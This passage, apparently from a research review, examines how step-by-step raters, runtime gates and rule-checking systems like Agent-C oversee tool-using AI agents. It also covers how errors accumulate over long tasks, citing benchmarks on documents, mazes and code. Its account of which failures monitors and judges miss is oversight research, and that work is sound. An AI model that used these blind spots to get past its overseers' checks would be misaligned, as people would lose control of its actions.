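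Often the best remedy for an omitted action is to require it before a step that the agent will almost certainly take. Kaptein and colleagues give several rules of this form, including one that blocks a high-risk agent's external actions unless the record already contains a person's approval. For the missing ramp, such a rule would block payment for a venue until the record contains a check of the entrance. This works only for requirements that somebody remembered when writing the rules, and agents do lose requirements partway through a task.

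### Facts outside the history

Suppose two venues have identical web pages, but one closes at six and the other at eleven. If the agent books without asking about closing times, the history up to the payment is the same for both, so a rater who sees all of it cannot tell which booking will fail. The rater could require the agent to ask about closing times and check that it does so before it pays. But the rater has to suspect that closing times matter, and there are always more questions the agent could ask about a venue.

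*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) develops a theory of training on the judgements of people who see only part of what happened. The rater forms a belief about the hidden part and compares runs on that basis. Even knowing exactly how the rater forms beliefs is generally not enough to fully determine what the rater wants, because different goals can produce the same comparisons. Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't remove this ambiguity.

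A fact can also be missing because nobody logged it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) found that recorded runs in common benchmarks rarely include approvals and never include timestamps. A rater can't tell from such a record whether an approval came before an action or whether a deadline had passed, even though the record looks complete.

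In other cases, the deciding event hasn't happened yet. For example, the speaker's plans may change after the payment, so that the workshop needs an evening session. At the time of payment, the run that will fail and the run that will succeed have the same history and the same hidden facts. Schneider's definition of a monitor excludes knowledge of future steps, and no live rater has it either. The rater can only estimate how likely a change is and decide whether a refundable booking is worth the extra cost. If changes are rare and refundable venues are expensive, approving the payment was the right decision even in the run that failed.

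A rater who sees the full history can spot the conflict as soon as the speaker's message arrives, and should stop the agent from printing a programme with an evening session, but by then the agent has already paid for the venue.

### Requirements on many runs

Some requirements apply to many runs taken together rather than to each run. For example, a company might want its support agent to answer within one minute on average across all conversations. The agent can meet this target despite a ten-minute delay in one conversation if it answers quickly enough in others, so a rater can't tell from that conversation alone whether the target is being met.

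Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements and developed a theory of them in *Hyperproperties* (2009). A property is a set of acceptable runs, whereas a *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by all the runs it could produce. The requirement on the average over all conversations is a hyperproperty. If the company instead required an average of one minute within each conversation, that would be an ordinary property, which a rater could check with the conversation's full history.

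Fair treatment is often a requirement of this kind. The rule "Nationality must not affect the loan decision" concerns what the agent would have done with a different form, so one rejected application can't show whether the agent broke it. If the agent always decided the same way on the same form, two applications that differed only in nationality but got different decisions would show a violation. Agents vary from run to run, so in practice a tester has to compare approval rates over many runs. Real applications seldom differ only in nationality, so the tester usually has to create matched pairs, as Farquhar and colleagues did by changing the nationality on the form.

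Rejecting steps can even cause a violation. Removing runs from a set that satisfies a safety property can't make the set violate it, so a rater who is too strict may waste effort but can't break the rule. Hyperproperties don't always work this way. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If we remove every run except those that output the secret, the system reveals it every time.

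An agent might schedule job interviews from London and be required to give applicants in London and Sydney the same chance. If a rater rejects every slot outside London office hours, each rejection has a sensible reason, but together they remove most of the slots that suit the Sydney applicants. This makes the process unfair, and nobody would find out by reviewing the decisions one at a time.

### What a gate can enforce

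*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory of monitors to agents that use tools and whose actions are often irreversible. A *gate* is given the actions that have already taken effect and the agent's next proposed action, which it allows, blocks or replaces. Ray requires that a gate never let a run break the policy and never interfere with a run that follows it.

Ray proves that a gate can do both exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise every acceptable beginning of a run. Such a gate follows the run and blocks any action that would make the beginning unacceptable. No gate can do both for other policies, because under them some failing run could still turn out well after each of its steps. The gate has to allow each step, since the run may still succeed, and so it allows the entire failing run. Replacing actions or deciding at random doesn't change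 this. Neither does referring blocked actions to a person who always answers correctly, and Ray makes no claim about people who sometimes answer wrongly.

The requirement that a gate recognise acceptable beginnings continues earlier work on what monitors can compute. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider corrected problems in previous work and described more precisely which policies a monitor can enforce.

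Irreversible actions make a gate weaker than some older mechanisms. Ray's example is the policy that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. In the classical theory, a mechanism that can hold actions back enforces this by queueing the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate has to decide immediately whether to allow the payment, so it may block a good run or allow a payment that is never confirmed. If the venue permits it, an organiser can recover the ability to wait by having the agent make a free reservation first.

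### Judges that make mistakes

The theorem assumes that the gate gets correct answers to any factual questions in the policy. A computer can work out whether the agent has spent more than $5,000, but deciding whether a venue is suitable for a wheelchair user takes judgement, and whoever judges will sometimes be wrong.

Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to a single decision with fixed information. A judge can miss fewer violations by blocking more acceptable actions, but its information limits how good that tradeoff can be. Neither a cleverer rule nor a combination of judges can beat the limit using the same information. Better information can't make the best tradeoff worse and may improve it. If violations and acceptable actions always look identical to the judge, it does no better than chance.

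Errors also accumulate over a run. Suppose that one proposed action in ten breaks a rule, that the judge misses 5% of those, and that all these events are independent. The chance that at least one violation gets through in H steps is

1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.05)ᴴ

This is about 10% for 20 steps and 63% for 200. These are clear violations that the judge happened to miss, unlike the small losses that a tolerant rater lets through on purpose.

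Ray tested 23 AI models as judges on 132 short instructions, shown without any history, of which 35 counted as violations. When Ray set each judge's threshold to miss at most 5% of violations, every judge had to block everything, because the sample contained too few violations to justify a less strict threshold. With a limit of 10%, a judge based on Gemma 2 9B missed only 1% of violations but also blocked 78% of acceptable instructions. A rater that blocks most good steps would soon make an agent useless, though larger samples would allow better thresholds.

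A small model in the same paper shows how much history can matter. A judge gives the agent's first proposal a high or low risk score. Proposals with a high score are violations 80% of the time, and those with a low score 20% of the time. If the gate blocks the first proposal, the agent makes a second one, which gets the same score regardless of how the first was scored. But the second proposal is a violation 60% of the time after a blocked high-scoring proposal, and only 2% of the time after a blocked low-scoring one. The gate can distinguish these two cases only if it stores the first score.

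| What the gate uses | Acceptable proposals blocked per run |
|---|---|
| Current score, one fixed threshold | 1.137 |
| Current score and step number | 0.863 |
| Everything so far | 0.551 |

Each gate here is the best of its type that keeps the risk of a violation to 5%. Memory reduces needless rejections by more than a third, although the judge is no better at scoring. The probabilities are invented, so the benefit for a real agent could be much larger or smaller.

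Ray also proves that recordings of an agent working without a gate aren't enough to predict how well a gate will perform. Two agents can behave identically until someone blocks them, after which one ends the task harmlessly and the other proposes a new violation. The second agent needs more supervision, even though its recordings look the same. A step rater's labels on finished runs, however accurate, therefore don't show what the agent would have done after a rejection. To find that out, someone has to reject the step and let the agent continue.

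### Rules over whole histories

A team that knows which history matters can write it into a rule. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), the usual language for such rules is *temporal logic*, which adds terms like "always", "eventually" and "at some earlier time" to ordinary logic. A rule about deletions might read:

always, for every file x: if the agent deletes x, then at some earlier time a person approved deleting x

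A rater who sees only the deletion can't apply this rule. A program that keeps a list of approvals can apply it every time.

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules. Developers write the rules in a small formal language. For example, a rule can require that the agent successfully check a customer's identity before opening an order, and that the order belong to that customer. Whenever the agent starts to call a tool, an automatic solver checks whether adding that call to the history would break a rule. If it would, the system has the model generate a different call. The researchers tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline.

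| Model | Rules followed, without Agent-C | Rules followed, with Agent-C | Tasks completed, without | Tasks completed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The agents also completed more tasks, which is encouraging because constant checking could have interfered with their work. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, because Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed about a quarter of the tasks even though it broke no rules. Following every rule in the list is a safety property, so it doesn't guarantee that the customer gets the right camera.

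Rules have limits too. Kekatos and colleagues note that this kind of monitoring doesn't cover the meaning of free text, so a rule can require an email to the guests but can't check whether the email makes sense. A long list of rules can also be hard to check for mistakes. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go up and down, no program can always determine whether a given set of rules would ever block anything. A program can determine this under tighter restrictions, including that counters only go up and are compared only with fixed limits. Rules restricted this way can still express spending caps and identity checks.

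People can use such rules and still make the decision themselves. Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as an action that a rule can call for, and the rule also determines what the reviewer sees. At the fifth workshop purchase, a rule could pause the agent and show the organiser the $4,800 already spent next to the $650 fare. The organiser would still be approving a single step, but would have the one number from the history needed to judge it.

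The table shows which failures an attentive rater could detect from each view and which a careful check of the final state would reveal.

| Failure | Single-step view | Full-history view | Final-state check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exceeds a limit | No | Yes, at the step that crosses the limit | Yes |
| Distant steps disagree | No | Yes, if the history contains both records | Yes |
| Steps in the wrong order | No | Yes, before the premature step takes effect | Often not, because the final state can be the same |
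| Omission | No | At a deadline, at a later step that depends on the missing one, or when the agent reports completion | Yes |
| Fact hidden from the rater | No | No, but the rater can demand a lookup | Yes, if the check uncovers the fact |
| Later event changes a step's effect | No | Not when the rater approves the step | Yes |
| Requirement on many runs | No | No | Not from one run |

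## Experiments on small errors that accumulate

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance that it gets 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In general, n steps of accuracy p all succeed with probability pⁿ. This model offers a simple explanation of how an agent can fail at long tasks even when few reviewers would complain about its accuracy on each step. Experiments suggest that the model is a good starting point but wrong in several details.

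Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how long a task an agent can manage. If H is the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s, then pᴴ = s, and taking logarithms gives

H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of one half and a per-step accuracy p close to 1, the feasible task length is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) steps. An accuracy of 99% allows 69 steps, 99.9% allows 693, and 99.99% allows about 6,900. An improvement of less than one percentage point can make tasks ten times as long feasible, though it would hardly show on a test of single steps.

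By the same arithmetic, step approval can greatly raise an agent's chance of success. Suppose a rater catches nine mistakes in ten, never rejects a correct step, and has the agent try again after each rejection. The error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The calculation holds only if the rater can recognise a mistake when it happens and the agent's accuracy stays the same throughout the run.

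### Keeping a running total

To test whether accuracy stays the same, Sinha and colleagues devised a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. In the main experiment, models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

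All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model's chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69. The researchers also scored each update separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell over the run, so the models were making new mistakes at a rising rate as well as carrying old ones forward.

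The history might have become too long for the models, or the mistakes in it might have been causing more mistakes. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with invented ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*. They reason that a language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and after many wrong answers another wrong answer is a likely continuation. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly but still got worse when it contained errors.

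For models like these, approving a mistake does more damage than making it, because an approved mistake stays in the history and makes the next one more likely. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a good deal. This was possible because the task requires only the latest total. Telling models to recheck their work had mixed results. Some did better at first, but the extra text filled the space for the history sooner. Rejecting a step might also do harm if the harness leaves the failed attempt where the model can see it, though the experiment didn't test this.

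Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had taught these models to aim for success rather than a likely continuation of the text, or that the models worked out each turn afresh because the harness removed their earlier reasoning. An agent that reasons before each action may therefore be much less vulnerable to self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues also judged that between 20% and 48% of the labelled failures from three agent benchmarks resembled self-conditioning. For example, a shopping agent kept rewording the same fruitless search. But an agent can get stuck for other reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that judging steps in these tasks is subjective.

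A rater with the dictionary, the previous total and a calculator could have caught every mistake in the running-total task. The experiment measures how fast unchecked errors build up, and it doesn't involve steps that look right but aren't.

### Longer problems go wrong sooner

A curve that matches pⁿ can be misleading about when the errors happen. Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025), in *seqBench*, gave models written descriptions of mazes with locked doors and asked for a complete route, including any detours to collect keys. The success rate fell exponentially with the number of actions L in the correct route:

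success rate = exp(−L / L₀)

L₀ ranged from 1.6 actions for a small Llama model to 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. L₀ is another way to express p in the pⁿ model, and a value of 85.7 corresponds to 98.8% accuracy per action.

Ramezanali and colleagues found that a mistake at step 5 was substantially more likely in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one. If each action had a fixed chance of error, it would be equally likely in both. The researchers think the complexity of the whole problem impairs the model's reasoning from the outset. Part of the reason may be that the models wrote the entire route in one go and couldn't see the result of each move, whereas an agent with tools normally can. The exponential curve shows how the total risk of error grows with the length of the task, but not where in the run errors are likely to occur. An agent that handles the first few steps of short tasks well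 may do worse on the first few steps of a long one.

The errors were often omissions. Llama 4 Maverick, a model examined more closely, proposed mostly correct actions but left out more of the necessary ones as routes got longer. A rater who checked each move against the map might not notice a forgotten key until the agent reached the locked door.

The kinds of errors that agents with tools make also change as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They defined a task's length as the fewest actions that would complete it, so a short task didn't count as long just because an agent kept failing at it. As tasks got longer, faulty plans and forgotten information came to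 dominate the failures. A single per-step accuracy p can't represent this, because a step that would be easy on its own may depend on a plan or a requirement from much earlier.

### Twenty edits to the same document

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested something closer to office work in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. It is hard to judge whether a model has edited a crystallography file correctly, so they used pairs of edits that cancel out. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original.

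Each model carried out ten such round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, starting each trip from the document the previous one had produced. Every interaction was a new session, so the model saw the current document and some related but irrelevant files, without any of its earlier conversations. A separate program for each field then compared the result with the original. The recipe program, for instance, treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as the same amount, but deducts points if 200 g has become 800 g.

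All 19 models damaged the documents. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost 25% of the content on average by the end, and the average loss across all models was 50%. The table compares some of the scores with those the models would have had if every round trip had preserved the same share of the document as the first.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Expected after 20 at a constant rate | Actual score after 20 |
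|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two interactions but finished nearly 16 points apart, so a short trial would have been a poor way to choose between them. All five models also did better than a constant rate of damage would predict. This may be partly because most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some edits were repeated. When GPT 5.4 repeated a single pair of edits ten times, it preserved almost 90% of the document, compared with about 67% when the edits varied. Laban and colleagues expect ten different pairs would have caused more damage than the main test did.

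Average scores fell smoothly, but scores in individual runs mostly didn't. Models often completed one round trip almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in the next. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, though only 38% of Gemini's runs contained such a drop, compared with 55% of GPT 5.4's. The stronger models differed from the weaker ones mainly in having fewer of these large drops and having them later. These results count against the idea that documents decay through many tiny errors. Small errors could still accumulate within a single round trip, because a 20-point drop could come from one bad decision or from dozens of altered numbers.

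The pattern is encouraging for step approval, because a rater who reliably caught every large drop, and got the model to redo the work properly, would have prevented most of the damage. Drops below 10 points added up to only about 6 points per run for GPT 5.4, 4 for Claude 4.6 Opus and 3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the worst case, though, a rater who tolerated losses of up to 10 points per round trip could let the entire document disappear over ten round trips.

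It is less clear whether a real rater would catch the errors. A rater who saw the document before and after each edit would have had the information needed to spot them. But while the weakest models mostly deleted content, which makes a document visibly shorter, the Claude models mostly left content in place but made it wrong. Laban and colleagues also tried GPT 5.4 as a judge of how well the final document matched the original. Its ratings correlated with the specialised programs' scores at 0.63, but at only 0.47 when the two documents were of similar length. AI judges tended to give high marks to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. The judge had access to both documents, so a rater could also have had both and still missed these errors.

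When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools to read and write files and run code, the models lost another 6 points on average. The software connecting the models to the tools was basic, and better software might have improved the scores. Scores also fell further on longer documents. By the end, GPT 5.4 scored 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 60 on documents of about 10,000.

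DELEGATE-52 covers only edits that can be undone, and nobody reviewed the work or asked for corrections. Results varied greatly by field. Of the 19 models, 17 could edit Python code with almost no loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. The scores will probably be outdated soon, since those of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, which came out in March 2026.

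### When errors can be corrected

The pⁿ model treats every error as final, but an agent that books the wrong train can often change the ticket. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps, and at each later step has a 10% chance of noticing and fixing it. In a long run, the chance that everything is in order at any given moment settles at

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

and stays there however long the task is. If one mistake in ten is irreversible, the pⁿ model still applies to those. The chance of avoiding them all is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. A rater with limited time should therefore concentrate on the steps that the agent can't undo.

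Agents' ability to recover from errors seems to vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues describe Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs where it goes badly off course and rarely recovers. These collapses have no clear connection with the model's working history filling up. Chen and colleagues conclude that the assumption of independent errors is a useful baseline but not an established law, because runs tend to turn out either fine or catastrophic, and nobody can yet reliably predict which.

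*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates error correction on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that made one mistake per thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes.

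The researchers treated every move as a separate task. A fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and answered with the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is correct with probability p, the votes are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that a lead of k votes selects the correct answer is

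1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and a required lead of k = 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the chance of finishing a million moves without error is about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The real system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

The method's weak point was its assumption that errors are independent. A few positions were much harder for the model than the rest, for no obvious reason, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in such answers. This barely changed the average error rate, but it made two wrong votes on the same move less common.

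Voting worked so well partly because the puzzle suits it. The supplied strategy determines a single correct move in every position, so the system can count identical answers. The position and the previous move contain everything needed to choose the next move, so the full history isn't necessary. No disk moves until the vote is over, so a wrong answer that gets outvoted does no harm. Following the strategy at every move always solves the puzzle, so correct steps can't combine into a failure.

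Arranging a workshop differs in nearly all these respects. Several venues may be acceptable, the right choice depends on what the agent has already bought, and payment may be final. Voting corrects random slips, but not mistakes that every copy of the model makes. For example, if all the copies overlook the request for step-free access, they will all vote for the venue with stairs.

Voting can fail even on simple tasks if the voters share a bad history. Sinha and colleagues tried majority votes in the running-total task and found only a slight improvement. One likely reason is that their voters all received the same long record of earlier answers, while each voter in the Hanoi system received only the current position. Meyerson and colleagues say it is not yet known which important problems people or models can break into such small, self-contained pieces. They also left the harder job of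 devising a strategy to later work, although a small trial in which agents split up multiplication problems themselves gave promising results.

### Do agents have a half-life?

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has data on a wider range of tasks. Its *time horizon* for a model is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple rule fitted METR's results on research and engineering tasks. The rule says that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the time horizon h is its half-life:

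success rate on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Forethought's web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* suggests that this may be because a task consists of many steps, any of which could end the attempt. The result is a version of the pⁿ model that measures task length in minutes instead of steps.

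Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, later withdrew the hypothesis after Gus Hamilton had reanalysed the data. Hamilton used a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which we can write as

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

This is Ord's original rule when κ (kappa) is 1. If κ is lower, the failure rate declines as tasks get longer. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model based on Hamilton's work, gives κ values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for people. The table shows how much difference a value of 0.7 would make.

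| Length of task | Success rate with κ = 1 | Success rate with κ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of the horizon | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 87% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 32% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 16% |

Compared with the original rule, agents do better on tasks beyond their horizon and worse on short ones.

This can be true even if accuracy falls during a run, because the curves compare success rates across tasks of different lengths and don't record when an agent went wrong. The failure rate can appear to decline simply because some tasks suit the agent better than others. Suppose an agent's accuracy stays constant within each task, at 99.9% per step on half its tasks and 98% on the rest. It completes 52% of 100-step tasks. If its overall failure rate were constant, it would complete 27% of 200-step tasks, but it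 completes 42%, because nearly all the successes come from the tasks that suit it.

Sinha and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that horizons on software tasks were doubling about every seven months. Most tasks in the original measurements took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the need for longer ones.

Time horizons measure outcomes, so they can't show whether someone approving each step would have prevented the failures. They do indicate roughly how much checking an agent still needs. For example, an agent with a 24-hour horizon would fail half the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. If its failure rate were constant, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 21 minutes. If the rate instead fell over time, with κ at 0.7, the limit would be about 3 minutes.

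## Experiments on early choices whose cost appears later

An agent can take a step that fits everything it has been told and still make the rest of the task harder. Suppose it is writing a program that has to read only one kind of file. It may reasonably build that assumption into the first function, and the functions it writes later will rely on it. If the user then asks for a second kind of file, the agent has to change all of them. The longer it has worked before then, the more it has to change.

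A high cost later doesn't prove that the choice was poor. Suppose the workshop organiser could pay a $200 fee to make the $2,300 venue booking refundable. The fee is worth paying if the chance of having to cancel is above

200 / 2,300 ≈ 9%

If the speaker had said that the schedule was still unsettled, the chance of a change was probably high enough to justify the fee, and a rater who approved the booking without it made a mistake. If there was no such warning and only one booking in fifty falls through, the rater was right to approve it. In general, flexibility that costs c now and would save s later is worth having if the probability p of needing it satisfies p × s > c. A rater can fairly be blamed for approving a choice only if it fails this test on the information available at the time.

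### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can build on their own earlier decisions. It has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets new requirements and its code from the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation or the tests. The requirements describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to design the internal structure itself.

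In one problem, the agent has to write a program that searches through source code. The first version searches only Python files, either for exact text or with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. An agent might write "Python" into the parts that choose files, apply the search rules and label the results. It then has to rewrite those parts at the second checkpoint to add JavaScript and C++, and again at the fifth to add Go, Rust and Java. An agent that put all language-specific code behind one interface would only have to add the new languages there.

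The first specification gave some warning of this:

| Checkpoint | New requirement | Sign of it in the first specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | JavaScript and C++ | Every search rule can have a list of languages, though only Python is allowed |
| 3 | Patterns that match the structure of code | Rules have a "kind", but the text allows "exactly these two" |
| 4 | Selecting parts of the code and fixing them automatically | None |
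| 5 | Go, Rust and Java | The same list of languages |

A list that can contain only one item strongly suggests that more will be added, so a reviewer could fairly have asked for a design that made languages easy to add. But a reviewer had little reason to expect the third checkpoint's request to match the structure of code, which a program built around regular expressions can't do without a major rewrite. The fifth checkpoint is harder than the second because matching structure requires the program to parse each new language, whereas a text search works much the same in all of them.

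Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This strict score includes the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one old bug can make all the later versions fail. Without the earlier tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1%. It passed the tests of the main requirements at 66.8% of checkpoints, so many of its failures involved details and edge cases. In June 2026, GPT 5.5 was still first on the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page, though it passed one fewer checkpoint by the strict measure. Stronger models released since then would probably do better.

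The researchers also measured *structural erosion*, which is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They calculate the complexity of each function as

mass = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a 100-line function with 16 paths has a mass of 160. If the rest of the program is four 25-line functions, each with 4 paths and a mass of 20, erosion is 160/240, or 67%. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code and 34% in 473 programs from public repositories. It rose over the course of 77% of the agents' runs.

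In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. By the end, it handled each of seven command-line options with its own pair of nearly identical branches. A reviewer looking at any one new pair would have seen a short, correct change that followed the existing style, so the function could grow this way without any single bad edit.

The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end. Telling agents to avoid bloated code helped at first, but erosion generally kept rising at about the same rate, except with GPT 5.4, whose code improved over the run. With these instructions, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

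SlopCodeBench can't establish that poor early designs caused the later failures. Later checkpoints may simply be harder, and a larger program costs more to read however well designed it is. Erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.17). The number of lines of code predicted cost much better (0.50). To isolate the effect of an early choice, researchers have to change that choice and keep the later task the same.

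### The same task from a different starting point

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, compared how well an agent could modify code written by an agent and code written by people. They took real programs that needed a fix or a new feature, deleted the contents of the relevant functions, and had an agent rewrite those functions. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all tests of existing behaviour and still lacked the requested change. The agent then attempted that change twice, once starting from its own version and once from the human one.

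Agents did worse on their own code than on human code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Each attempt ran only once, and some groups were small, so the individual figures are noisy. But when only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one on human code 64% of the time.

Standard measures of the starting code's complexity and length didn't predict these differences. A better predictor was whether the agent's version treated invalid input or errors differently from the human version. For example, the agent's function might return an empty value when something is missing, while the human version reports an error. Both versions pass the tests at first, but the agent's version fails when a later change depends on that error. An AI judge traced the later failure to a difference of this kind in about a fifth of the cases it examined. An attentive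 reviewer might well have objected to hiding an error, so some of these failures were foreseeable.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about design. They built 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later task both from the developers' code and from the code the agents had written for the earlier tasks. Their success on the new task was 5.6 points lower when they started from their own code. The gap was 14 points if all the earlier tests also had to pass.

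Most of this came from code that was already failing tests. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code failed some earlier tests before the new task began, and in over a quarter of those the agent hadn't produced a valid change in the previous task. Agents almost never repaired these failures. When their earlier code passed all the tests so far, they did about as well on the new task as they did with the developers' code, scoring 1.4 points worse (95% confidence interval from 4.0 points worse to 1.1 points better).

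The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Patel and colleagues found an average loss of 4 points on bug fixes, which is at the edge of that interval. Pan and colleagues' tasks also required only small changes, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions, which left little room for design. And the agents whose code passed every earlier test may have made better choices than usual. Still, a rater could expose most of the damage that Pan and colleagues measured by rerunning all the earlier tests after each task, without judging the design.

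Tests for the current task may not expose the cost of an early choice. In one case, an agent had to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python, which had dropped a function the program used. The developers had defined a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later, the project gained new code that relied on the shared replacement. The agent's version lacked it, so 8 of 10 tests failed on an apparently unrelated task. A reviewer could have preferred the more general fix from the start. But the later code was written to fit the developers' choice, so the comparison was bound to favour it.

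Untidy code by itself seems to affect how much work an agent does more than whether it succeeds. For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made a clean and a messy version of each of six programs, with identical behavior and the same overall architecture. In 660 trials, Claude Code solved tasks equally often in both versions. On clean code, it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells code-quality tools, so the lack of an effect on success is the more persuasive result.

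*Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (Sagenschneider, 2026) compared two designs of a web service by having Claude Opus 4.8 make the same sixty changes to each. In one design, new rules accumulated inside an existing function. In the other, each rule became a separate function in a pipeline. Total complexity ended up about the same. The single-function version was cheaper and quicker to work on and easier to understand, although its complexity was concentrated in fewer places. Sagenschneider is affiliated with the framework behind the pipeline version, so bias is unlikely to explain the result. A reviewer who rejected the concentrated design on general principles would have made this project more expensive.

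### First moves that look best

Software can usually be rewritten, though this takes extra work. Planning problems allow a cleaner test of early choices, because researchers can force the first move and see what follows. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer questions by following links through a network of facts. They included traps, meaning first links that looked more relevant than the alternatives but led away from the answer.

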